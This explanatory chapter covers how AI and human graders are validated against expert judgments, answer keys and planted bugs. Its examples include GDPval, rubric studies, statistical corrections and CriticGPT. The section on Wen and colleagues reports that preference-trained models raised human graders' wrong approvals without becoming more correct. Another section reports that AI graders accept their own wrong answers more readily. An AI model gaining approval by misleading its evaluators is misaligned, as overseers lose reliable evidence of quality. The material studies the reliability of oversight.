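An AI grader's measured accuracy also depends on which experts it is compared with. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared three AI graders with two independent groups of physicians on the same 82,500 rubric decisions. All three agreed more with one group than the other, and the best grader had a macro F1 of 0.844 against the first group and 0.808 against the second.

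An overall figure can also hide weak spots. In *MedRealMM* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with a physician panel more closely on negative criteria (0.920 on AC1, another chance-corrected coefficient) than on positive ones (0.768). Part of the difference may arise because replies rarely contain the listed errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating an AI grader separately on every criterion, because a grader that recognises complete answers may still misjudge whether a treatment is safe.

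### GDPval: professionals compare finished work

GDPval covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years of experience, who turned their own real work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

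For a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals from the same occupation saw the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabelled products. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers sampled each model three times per task and had three people grade each sample. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human product in 47.6% of comparisons.

The grading was only partly blind. The researchers removed model names from the files but didn't change the writing style, so a grader could guess the origin from OpenAI's em dashes or Claude's use of the first person. Grok's outputs occasionally included its name. A professional who dislikes AI-written work could therefore have recognized it and marked it down regardless of its quality.

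To calculate agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues code a preference for the model's product as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human's as 0:

Agreement = average of 1 − |first grade − second grade|

Experts agreed with each other at 70.8% on this measure, and an AI grader built on GPT-5 agreed with experts at 65.7%. These figures aren't comparable with the MT-Bench percentages because the measure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Two graders choosing at random would score 50% if they always picked a winner, and 56% if they chose equally often between the first output, the second output and a tie.

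Seventy-one percent is low for people with this much experience. The researchers also showed further experts the GPT-5 products that had lost to the human version. In 23% of these second ratings, the expert preferred GPT-5's product.

The five-point gap between the AI grader and the experts leaves out 12 tasks that the AI grader could not handle reliably, such as those that require internet access. The gap is also an average across models. The AI grader matched experts less well on the work of capable OpenAI models, possibly because it favours answers like its own. Those are the models OpenAI would most need it to grade. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

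Other researchers have since reused GDPval's tasks without its expensive professional graders. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports that three small AI graders gave the same verdict in 72.3% to 77.2% of pairwise checks. This measure of agreement is stricter than GDPval's, but agreement among AI graders doesn't show that they would agree with a professional.

### What rubrics do for reliability

A rubric replaces one broad judgment with several narrow ones, which leaves graders less room to differ. Nagl reports that in a German mock exam in public law, grades spanned 5.25 points on average when graders had no point scheme and 2.94 points when they had one. German law exams use a scale from 0 to 18, so the difference can decide whether a student passes.

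Without such help, agreement among lawyers is modest. In a 1968 study, 17 American law professors graded the same essays, and the intraclass correlation for a single grader was 0.58. It was 0.63 for three blind reviewers of German case solutions in a recent benchmark that Nagl helped build. On 15 German exam scripts, each graded by 15 or 16 people who had the model solution, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average.

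More detail doesn't always help an AI grader. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, compared several ways of giving a rubric to a language model. The simplest was to put the experts' rubric in one prompt and ask for a score. In another, a model first rewrote the rubric with more structure and explicit rules. The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert score, as a share of the scale:

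| Material graded | Original rubric | Rewritten rubric | Non-expert people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.159 |
| Answers on specialised biology | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.187 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.436 | not tested |
| Attempts to order DNA online | 0.038 | 0.133 | not tested |

Splitting the rubric into weighted sub-criteria also raised the error on harmful requests, to 0.235. But judging one item at a time sometimes helped smaller models. It reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers from 0.263 to 0.155.

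The comparison with human graders was a pilot. Three administrative assistants graded 47 of the essays, and three research assistants with little background in biology graded the 48 biology answers. After Dev and colleagues adjusted for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's advantage was 3 points on the essays and a statistically insignificant 1.5 points on the biology answers. GPT-4.1 also cost over a thousand times less. This is a reasonable case for replacing untrained graders, but it is weak evidence for replacing biologists, whose scores were the standard for comparison. All the models in the study are now old.

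### What rubrics leave out

Graders using a rubric can only add or deduct points for what its writer thought of. If a reply to the lithium question also recommends a dangerous dose of another drug, it loses no points unless a criterion mentions doses. Graders who follow the rubric will all miss the error, so their agreement won't reveal it.

Nagl describes a case of this kind from a Polish exam for the board that hears public procurement appeals. An AI grader given the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis scored three judgments written by language models at 85 to 90 points out of 100. The official committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points. Apparently, points for many small merits had added up to high grades for rulings that no court could use.

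Rubrics can also miss differences in overall quality that experts see at once. In *JudgmentBench*, another of the studies in Nagl's survey, practising attorneys graded answers deliberately written at three levels of quality. Their rankings correlated with the intended order at 0.91 when they compared answers in pairs and at 0.15 when they used rubrics. GPT-5.4 did worse than the attorneys at comparing pairs (0.38) and about as badly with rubrics (0.20).

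This is some of the strongest evidence against rubrics, because the intended quality level is a standard independent of the graders. But the levels came from prompts that made an answer better or worse in every respect, and such differences are easy to see when answers are compared side by side. Real answers are often better in one way and worse in another. Nobody had validated those rubrics against graded answers either, so the rubrics themselves may have been poor.

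Like the MT-Bench votes, GDPval's pairwise win rate combines several qualities into one score, so it doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. It also counts a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong if someone used them.

### Is expert consensus a criterion?

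One argument for treating an expert panel's grades as the criterion is that nothing better is available. No test can determine whether a legal memo is persuasive, and patients' recovery could take years to observe and would also depend on everything else that happened to them. Experts at least know what to look for, and averaging their grades removes much of the individual noise. In the 1968 study, a single law professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, but the average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96.

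The argument against averaging experts' grades is that it removes only the errors they don't share. Nagl cites studies in which law exam grades rose with answer length, legible handwriting and legal jargon. If most professors give higher grades for jargon, a larger panel will do so more consistently.

Discussion between the experts doesn't necessarily solve this. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, studied replies to people with psychosis. Two raters applied seven safety criteria with a kappa of 0.80, then settled their disagreements together. The best AI grader reached a kappa of 0.75 against the resulting labels. But the raters revisited only the judgments on which they had differed, so any mistake they both made stayed in the final labels. The criteria also rest on clinical opinion. One of them penalizes a reply for questioning the user's delusion at all,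 and two raters can apply that rule perfectly whether or not it is good for patients.

Consensus can also exclude a sound minority view. In a Thai bar exam study that Nagl covers, three examiners disagreed about how to grade some answers because the rules did not cover them. Of 26 AI graders, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, although it was defensible. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests preserving disagreement on questions of taste or culture, and treating it as a warning sign on questions with a factual answer, such as whether two drugs can be taken together.

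Shared blind spots tend to come to light when someone from outside the panel looks. HealthBench's rubrics assume particular emergency numbers, medicines and insurance systems, and Japanese specialists noticed. Hisada and colleagues graded 18 models with a plain translation and with a version adapted to Japan. On the criteria they had changed, 17.7% of verdicts flipped, against 7.3% when they merely repeated the grading. The ranking of the models stayed broadly the same, so a leaderboard would have given little warning. (The Japanese version isn't fully independent either, since specialists adopted GPT-5.5's draft for 80.7% of the criteria.)

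An expert panel is therefore a good standard for judging whether experts would accept an answer. Its grades are often also the best available evidence that the answer is correct or safe, but researchers still have to establish that the grades are valid for that purpose. They can at least check the factual parts separately and recruit some experts with different training or from other countries.

### Correcting AI grades with a small expert sample

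If expert verdicts are the accepted standard, researchers don't need them for every output. They can have experts grade a random sample, measure the AI grader's errors on that sample, and use them to correct its total across all outputs.

Suppose that an AI grader passes 80% of a model's outputs. On the expert-graded sample it has a sensitivity of 0.95, so it passes 95% of the good outputs, and a specificity of 0.70, so it passes 30% of the bad ones. If p is the true share of good outputs, the observed pass rate must be:

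0.80 = 0.95p + 0.30(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the general correction:

p = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here p = 0.50/0.65 = 0.77, so the true pass rate is about 77%. Out of 1,000 outputs, the grader wrongly passes about 69 bad ones and wrongly fails about 38 good ones, which partly cancel out. The correction can matter more when comparing models. If a second model has an observed pass rate of 60%, its true rate is 0.30/0.65, or 46%. The true gap between the models is therefore about 31 points, but the AI grader's pass rates differ by only 20.

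The method depends on accurate estimates of the two error rates. In a sample of 100 outputs, only about 23 would be bad, so the estimate of specificity could easily be off by 10 points. A specificity of 0.60 would give a true pass rate of 73%, and one of 0.80 would give 80%. The error rates can also change from one model to the next, as they do with GDPval's AI grader, so each model needs its own expert sample. The correction adjusts only the overall pass rate and doesn't identify the 69 bad outputs that were marked as passes.

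Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to any kind of score and provides a valid margin of error:

Corrected average = average AI grade on all outputs + average of (expert grade − AI grade) on the expert sample

Suppose the AI grader passes 80% of 2,000 outputs. On a separate random sample of 200, it passes 160 and the experts pass 154. The experts' pass rate is therefore 3 percentage points lower than the AI grader's on that sample, and subtracting this difference from 80% again gives a corrected pass rate of 77%. If the AI grader and the experts disagree on 22 of the 200, the corrected rate has a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 3.0 points for the 200 expert grades alone. Without the AI grader, the researchers would need about 280 expert grades to get the same precision.

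The outputs that experts grade must be a random sample, because the average difference in a convenience sample may not hold for the rest.

### How many expert reviews are needed

In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) asks how many expert grades a study should plan for. Researchers commonly check an AI grader against some expert grades, declare it good enough, and then discard the expert grades. Kim instead treats the expert grades as the quantity to estimate and uses AI grades only to fill in for outputs the experts did not review.

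Let n* be the number of expert reviews a study would need without any AI grades. Let R² be the share of the variance in expert grades that the AI grades can predict. However many outputs the AI grader processes, the number of expert reviews cannot fall below:

Minimum expert reviews = n* × (1 − R²)

The AI grades already supply the predictable part of the experts' verdicts, and extra AI grades make that part more precise. Only experts can supply the rest. For a study that would otherwise need 200 reviews, the floor is:

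| Correlation of AI-based predictions with expert grades | R² | Minimum expert reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 150 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 102 |
| 0.84 | 0.70 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 20 |

A correlation of 0.70 (an R² of 0.49) saves slightly less than half of the expert reviews, though it would look respectable in most papers. With an R² of 0.70 and 2,000 AI grades, Kim calculates that 65 expert reviews are enough, close to the minimum of 60. If R² is zero, even a million AI grades would not replace any expert reviews.

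Running a weak AI grader on more outputs therefore saves few expert reviews. In a study that would need 100 expert reviews without AI grades, doubling the AI grades from 200 to 400 lowers the number of expert reviews needed from 95 to 92 if R² is 0.1, compared with a drop from 33 to 25 if R² is 0.8.

Experts should also spend more of their time on outputs where the AI grader predicts their grades poorly. Kim cites research on empathic communication in which the weighted kappa between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, depending on the aspect being graded. In Kim's example, the outputs are split evenly between two types, and the AI grader predicts expert grades with an R² of 0.8 for the first type and 0.3 for the second. The most efficient design uses 94 expert reviews, 33 of the first type and 61 of the second. A badly balanced design needs 195 for the same precision. The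 gain over sampling both types at the same rate is smaller, at most about 13% in the cases Kim tried.

R² has to be estimated in a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, the main study will have too few expert reviews. R² can also be high because the experts and the AI grader share a bias, such as favouring long answers. The formula then gives a lower number of expert reviews, and the corrected score keeps the experts' preference for length, with a narrower margin of error.

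## Human graders checked against answer keys before and after preference training

Reading questions and programming problems can have an answer key, unlike treatment plans and legal memos, so researchers can count how often human graders are wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) counted the errors the same people made when grading a language model's outputs before and after preference training. The usual form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect people's ratings of outputs, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and adjust the language model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. If people also grade the finished model, the training is evaluated by the same human approval it was designed to increase.

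In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program for a contest problem. The graders judged whether each output was right without AI help.

### Where the answer keys came from

The reading questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a collection that researchers also use in debate experiments. Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers to produce four-option questions about stories and articles of roughly 4,000 words. Three to five other people then read each text with no time limit and answered the questions. The majority answer, counting the writer's own, became the key. Pang and colleagues dropped a question if no option won more than half the votes, or if most readers did not consider it clear and answerable. This left 6,737 of 7,620 questions.

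The key is therefore a consensus of human readers, but they had far more time than the graders in the later study. The readers agreed fairly well (a median alpha of 0.71). Pang and colleagues also had three new readers answer each of 367 questions, and the majority answer matched the key 93.5% of the time. *L-Eval* (2023), a test suite that reuses 202 of the questions, corrected or deleted some of them because of annotation errors, so some of the mismatches may be errors in the key.

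Random errors in the key can't explain a rise in grading errors. If the key is wrong on a share k of the questions, regardless of the grader's verdict, the difference between two measured error rates shrinks to (1 − 2k) times its true size. With k at 6.5%, a true difference of 10 points would be measured as 8.7 points.

For programs, the key is a set of tests, each consisting of an input and the expected output. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, collected 10,000 problems and their tests from coding-contest websites. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test. The problems in the test portion have 21.2 tests on average, though some have only two. (Wen and colleagues give an average of 34.)

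With so few tests, a wrong program can pass by luck, and a grader who rightly rejects it is then marked wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues manually checked one model's passing programs on problems with two or three tests. With two tests, 8 of 12 passing programs were wrong, and with three tests, 1 of 6 were. They put the false positive rate below 1%, but they divided by all the problems with that number of tests, nearly all of which the model had failed. The share of passing programs that are wrong is a better measure of whether a pass can be trusted. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports a share of 60% in a manual check of 50 APPS problems that a model had "solved". That model had 10,000 attempts at each problem, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass, so the share is probably much lower when a model gets one attempt.

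### How the graders worked

The reading graders were 35 native English speakers from a freelancing site, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They had the full text but only three minutes per question, much less than most people need to read 4,000 words. The programming graders were 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per question and could run the program on their own tests. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, and kept those who did acceptably in a practice round. Graders earned more for correct verdicts, did not know which model had produced an output, and never saw the same question twice.

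Each grader chose one of five confidence levels from 0% to 100%, and Wen and colleagues counted only the levels above 50% as approval. An unsure grader therefore counted as rejecting the output, which lowered the false positive rate.

The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. One used a task-specific reward model based on human judgments of answers to similar questions, and the other used a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the graders, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

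### Approval rose, but correctness barely moved

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Grading error, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases, so a developer who saw only the approval rates would have wrongly reported an improvement in all three. After training with the task-specific reward, graders were wrong more than half the time. They had been only slightly better than chance before training, probably because of the time limit. Wen and colleagues had no group that answered the questions without seeing a model's output, so the effect of the time limit can't be separated from the effect of the model's argument.

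The changes in approval and error also show which kind of mistake became more common. The error rate is the share of outputs wrongly approved plus the share wrongly rejected, while approval minus correctness is the first share minus the second. If correctness stays constant:

Rise in wrong approvals = (rise in approval + rise in error) / 2

Rise in wrong rejections = (rise in error − rise in approval) / 2

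For programs, wrong approvals rose by about 14 per 100 outputs, while wrong rejections barely changed. With the general reward, wrong approvals rose by about 8 per 100 and wrong rejections fell by 1. With the task-specific reward, wrong approvals rose by about 11 per 100 and wrong rejections by about 5.

The false positive rates are less precise than they appear in the table, because Wen and colleagues calculated them only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 of the 250 in each task. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, sampling error alone could move the 18-point rise for programs by about 13 points either way. The direction of the change is more certain, since error rates rose for nine of the ten programming graders and more than 70% of the reading graders. The graders didn't spend less time on the trained model's outputs. They used the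 full three minutes on the reading questions both times, and averaged 558 seconds per program after training, compared with 540 before.

Approval can also understate a real improvement. Wen and colleagues trained other versions of the models directly on the answer key and had people grade their outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than after preference training. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found a similar effect in school mathematics. Training a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder to judge for people with limited time.

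### How much more graders would help

For the programs, Wen and colleagues report that the verdicts of different graders correlated at 0.63 with each other and at 0.49 with the test results. The attenuation formula can estimate how much of the shortfall in the second figure comes from noise in individual verdicts. Take 0.63 as the reliability of one grader and assume that the test results contain no random error, so that their reliability is 1:

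Corrected correlation = 0.49 / √(0.63 × 1) = 0.62

This is the estimated correlation between the test results and the average verdict of an unlimited number of similar graders. Smaller panels fall in between:

| Graders per program | Reliability of the average verdict | Correlation with the test results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.62 |

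Three graders would give more than half of the possible gain, and the next seven would add little. Even an unlimited panel would explain only 38% of the variance in the test results (0.62 squared), because averaging can't remove mistakes that the graders share. The two-test reward correlated with the graders' verdicts at 0.59, so passing two easy tests predicted approval better than passing all the tests did.

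The calculation assumes that the graders are interchangeable and that their individual errors are independent. It also assumes that both correlations come from comparable sets of programs, but Wen and colleagues don't specify which programs they used. If the figures pool outputs from before and after training, 0.49 combines two levels of validity. If errors in the tests lowered the reliability of their results to 0.9, the corrected correlation would be 0.65. Leniency may also explain part of the remaining gap, because yes-or-no verdicts can't correlate perfectly with a key unless graders pass the same share of programs as the key does.

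### Problems with the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and argue, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that the reading results come from an unrealistic training setup. During training, the code cut the texts so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of questions became unanswerable. The reward model did not receive the text, so it could score answers only by how the argument sounded.

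Chandna and colleagues then retrained with the general reward, but supplied the full text, used a newer model (Llama 3.1) and had it reason before answering. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, correctness stayed close to chance, so access to the full text accounts for much of the gain.

Wen and colleagues replied that the restrictions were part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. That is a reasonable defence of hiding the text from the reward model, but a less convincing one for hiding it from the language model, since a developer who wanted correct answers would let the language model read the text it was answering questions about.

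The critique doesn't change the graders' error counts, including the 70.2% of wrong answers they approved after the model was trained with the general reward. But it seriously weakens any claim that ordinary preference training would raise error rates by this much. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human grading, so it is unknown how accurately people would judge their better-trained model. They also did not retrain the programming model, whose training data had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut off.

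The original models, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B, were also small and are now old. Professional programmers with an afternoon would probably catch more errors than students with ten minutes, though they would also have to check programs from much stronger models.

### Validity can be lost when the graded model changes

In these experiments, the graders' error rates rose by 7 to 16 percentage points when the model changed, even though the graders, questions and time limits stayed the same. A validation study of the old model's outputs would not have predicted this increase.

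Statistical correction doesn't solve this if the error rates are out of date. Suppose that 35% of a model's programs are correct, close to the programming model's starting level, and that graders approve 66% of the correct programs and 29.6% of the wrong ones. They approve 42% overall. After training, correctness is still 35%, but graders now approve 47.9% of the wrong programs, so overall approval rises to 54%. A developer who applies the earlier correction with the old error rates gets:

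(0.54 + 0.704 − 1) / (0.66 + 0.704 − 1) = 0.67

The developer would conclude that correctness had almost doubled, when it had not changed. Raw approval rose by 12 points but the corrected figure rises by 32, so in this case the correction makes the mistake worse.

AI graders have the same problem. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own, after adjustment for how lenient the grader was and how convincing each model's errors were in general. At those odds, a grader that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept 37% to 68% of its own. An AI grader's false positive rate on other models' outputs is therefore a poor estimate of its rate on its own outputs.

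A grader's accuracy also depends on the strength of the model it grades. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 AI graders with 15 models and found that graders accepted nearly all correct answers from the strongest models, and that their ability to detect errors also varied with the graded model's strength. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests graders on individual steps of difficult mathematics, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 grade one another's work and their own. Errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, were the easiest to catch. Developers usually validate a grader on existing models and then use it on a stronger one, so they should expect it to miss more errors than it did in validation.

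## CriticGPT: code reviewers tested on deliberately inserted bugs

If graders miss more errors as models improve, one remedy is to give them an AI assistant that points errors out. OpenAI tested this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert bugs into ChatGPT's answers so that the researchers would know what there was to find. CriticGPT is long obsolete, but researchers still plant errors to test graders, and the experiment shows what this method can and can't measure.

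### From planted bug to blind rating

The material was short answers to ChatGPT requests, each at least half Python code. The main experiment had four steps:

1. A contractor edits the code to insert a subtle bug and describes it as if they had found it in a code review. In one example, a function should return n separate lists. After the edit it returns n references to a single list, so changing one changes them all.
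2. The contractor checks that an AI critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts, and otherwise tries a trickier bug. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule.
3. Other contractors review the code and write a critique, either from scratch or by editing one that CriticGPT has already filled in. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT also write critiques on their own.
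4. Raters from the same pool compare four critiques of the same code without knowing who wrote them. They see the description of the bug and rate, from 1 to 7, whether each critique caught it, whether the critique missed any other serious problem, whether it contains a nitpick or an invented problem, and how good it is overall. Nobody rates their own critique.

The researchers repeated the comparison on naturally occurring bugs from ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear problem. They used that rater's note as the description of the bug.

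Raters agreed more often on whether a critique caught the described bug than on whether it was complete or contained nitpicks. They also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better when they had a description of the bug. The appendix comparison is between planted bugs with a description and poorly rated real answers without one, so some of the difference may come from the code. A description lets raters check whether a critique caught the recorded bug, but they still have to judge whether any other problems it reports are real.

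### What the reviewers caught and what they invented

McAleese and colleagues give exact figures for overall preference on natural bugs, and show the other rates only in charts:

| Who wrote the critique | Preferred to an unassisted person's critique, natural bugs | Completeness, both sets | Invented problems, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 50% by definition | Lowest | Fewest |
| Person starting from CriticGPT's critique | 60.4% | Much higher | In between |
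| CriticGPT alone | 62.8% | About as high | Most |

CriticGPT and ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than people working alone, and raters preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues say people caught fewer bugs mainly because their reviews were shorter, then because they were unfamiliar with particular software libraries, and only then because the bugs were difficult. People told to list every possible problem might therefore have done better.

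The paper's margins of error are given at only 69% confidence. At the usual 95%, the intervals for the preference rates are about 56% to 65% for the assisted person and 58% to 67% for CriticGPT alone. Both beat the unassisted person, but the difference between CriticGPT and the assisted person is well within the margin of error.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform" those without it 60% of the time. This is the share of comparisons in which a rater preferred the assisted critique, counting ties as half. It doesn't show that people's grades became more accurate.

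### Two claims with different baselines

Reviewers assisted by CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than unassisted reviewers, but their critiques also included more invented problems. The gain in completeness is evidence of incremental validity over unaided people.

The human-AI team caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, but invented fewer problems. This is because people often deleted CriticGPT's comments or left them unchanged, and more rarely added their own. Deleting comments can remove false alarms but can't catch more bugs.

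CriticGPT could also have invented fewer problems by saying less, which needs no human. To measure this trade-off, the researchers had a search procedure generate many candidate critiques for each answer and pick the one with the highest score:

Score = predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also invent more problems. The researchers tried four bonus sizes and plotted how complete the critiques were against how well they avoided nitpicks and invented problems. The human-AI team did better than the resulting curve, so people removed false alarms more selectively than changing the bonus could.

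Whether the team is also better than a person alone depends on how much harm false alarms do. Suppose that on 100 programs a person catches 40 bugs and raises 10 false alarms, CriticGPT catches 70 and raises 40, and the team catches 70 and raises 25. The team is better than CriticGPT because it catches as many bugs with fewer false alarms. It is better than the person only if the benefit of catching 30 more bugs outweighs the harm from 15 more false alarms. That seems likely before a software release, when someone will check each comment anyway. It is less clear for training data, since OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes gave wrong labels after reading about bugs that didn't exist.

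### Did assistance make verdicts more accurate?

A better critique is useful for grading only if it leads to a better verdict. McAleese and colleagues tested this in an experiment reported in their appendix. For difficult contest problems, they paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors saw AI critiques of both and had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running any code. The critiques did not significantly improve their accuracy.

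The critic was an early version without the search procedure. It also had only one attempt at each critique, whereas the researchers had sampled many solutions from GPT-4 to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart. The finished CriticGPT might therefore have helped. But this was the paper's only direct test of human verdicts against an independent answer key, so it is the most relevant test for anyone who wants accurate grades.

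A more favourable result comes from ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Contractors read CriticGPT's critiques of the answers in which it reported a problem, and in 24% of these answers they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures are hard to compare because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. The contractors had also read the critiques, and there is no answer key to show how often this led to a wrong rating.

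Later evidence on assisted reviewers is also mixed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor issues but did not find additional serious ones or save time.

### Planted bugs as a criterion

In ordinary code, nobody can count the bugs that every reviewer missed. When bugs are planted, the person who inserts each one records it before anyone reviews the code, so raters can tell when a critique misses it, even if they would all have overlooked it themselves.

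The planted bugs in this experiment weren't a neutral sample, though, since contractors selected them partly for being missed by an AI critic. If a critic catches a bug with probability q on each attempt, the chance that it misses at least once in three independent attempts is:

Chance of passing the filter = 1 − q³

A bug that the critic catches half the time has a 0.875 probability of passing the filter, and one that it catches 95% of the time has a 0.14 probability. If contractors started with equal numbers of these two kinds and kept those that passed, the critic's average catch rate would fall from 72.5% to about 56%. The filter therefore makes AI critics look worse than they would on unselected planted bugs, so it can't explain why they beat people.

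CriticGPT's training favored it on planted bugs, because most of its training data also contained them. Before the researchers added the search procedure, CriticGPT did better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned not to mention many types of error that contractors rarely planted.

The natural bugs were also a biased sample, because a person had already caught every one. They were less severe on average than the planted bugs and easier for people to find. Neither set represents the natural errors that people usually miss, which are the main reason for wanting an assistant.

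Planted errors can also be too easy. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, had 12 language models review code for computer chips without running it. On the same 42 designs, the models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the artificial one in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Simulation, rather than a human reviewer, identified the real bugs in another language model's failed code. A program created each artificial bug by changing a single operator, which may stand out more than a mistake in model-written code that looks right. A catch rate on planted errors is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the errors were made and selected.

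### False alarms on correct code

Both of CriticGPT's main test sets contained only code with a known bug. Raters judged whether critiques invented problems, but nobody measured how often CriticGPT would raise a false alarm about a correct program. That rate matters because a reviewer could avoid missing any planted bug by rejecting every program.

Mahmud included a correct version of each design. Across the 114 designs, the 12 models missed 59 of 1,368 buggy versions (4%) and rejected 325 of 1,368 correct ones (24%). GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the bugs but rejected 58.8% of the correct versions, so it would have looked excellent in a test with only buggy code. In a project where 10% of the designs are buggy, about 16% of GPT-4.1's rejections would be justified, compared with about 86% for Claude Haiku 5.5, which missed 3.5% of the bugs and rejected 1.8% of the correct versions. Mahmud also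 cites *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which found that language models systematically reject correct Python code too.

A reviewer can also reject buggy code for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs but identified the actual defect in only 41%. CriticGPT's raters guarded against this by checking whether a critique mentioned the recorded bug. When Mahmud had GPT-4.1 trace the logic and give its reasons before its verdict, instead of afterwards, its accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected correct code less often.

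People with AI help face the same trade-off. *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025) compared 30 people who wrote software tests with a language model to 48 who had written them by hand. The researchers ran the tests on 37 versions of a program, each with one planted defect, and on a clean version, where a failed test is a false alarm. Of the 30 people with AI help, 29 found at least one defect, compared with 41 of the 48 without it. But 27 of the 30 raised at least one false alarm, compared with 32 of the 48. Some of this difference may reflect how many tests each person wrote.

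False alarms take time to investigate. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped rewarding reports of security flaws after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%. In the paper's own experiments, more than 80 AI agents, some instructed to find fault, unanimously endorsed a supposed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, but a single practical test showed that it didn't exist.

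OpenAI later gave priority to avoiding false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Its successor can search a whole code repository and run programs. They wanted each comment to be worth the reader's time:

Value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

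Setting the value to zero gives the lowest acceptable probability that a comment is correct:

Minimum P(correct) = (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a comment takes 10 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 20. If a real bug would take up 60 minutes later, comments need to be right at least 37.5% of the time to save time overall. For a small defect that would take up 15 minutes, they need to be right 86% of the time. Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms when an automated reviewer checks code during training, where no person has to read the comments.

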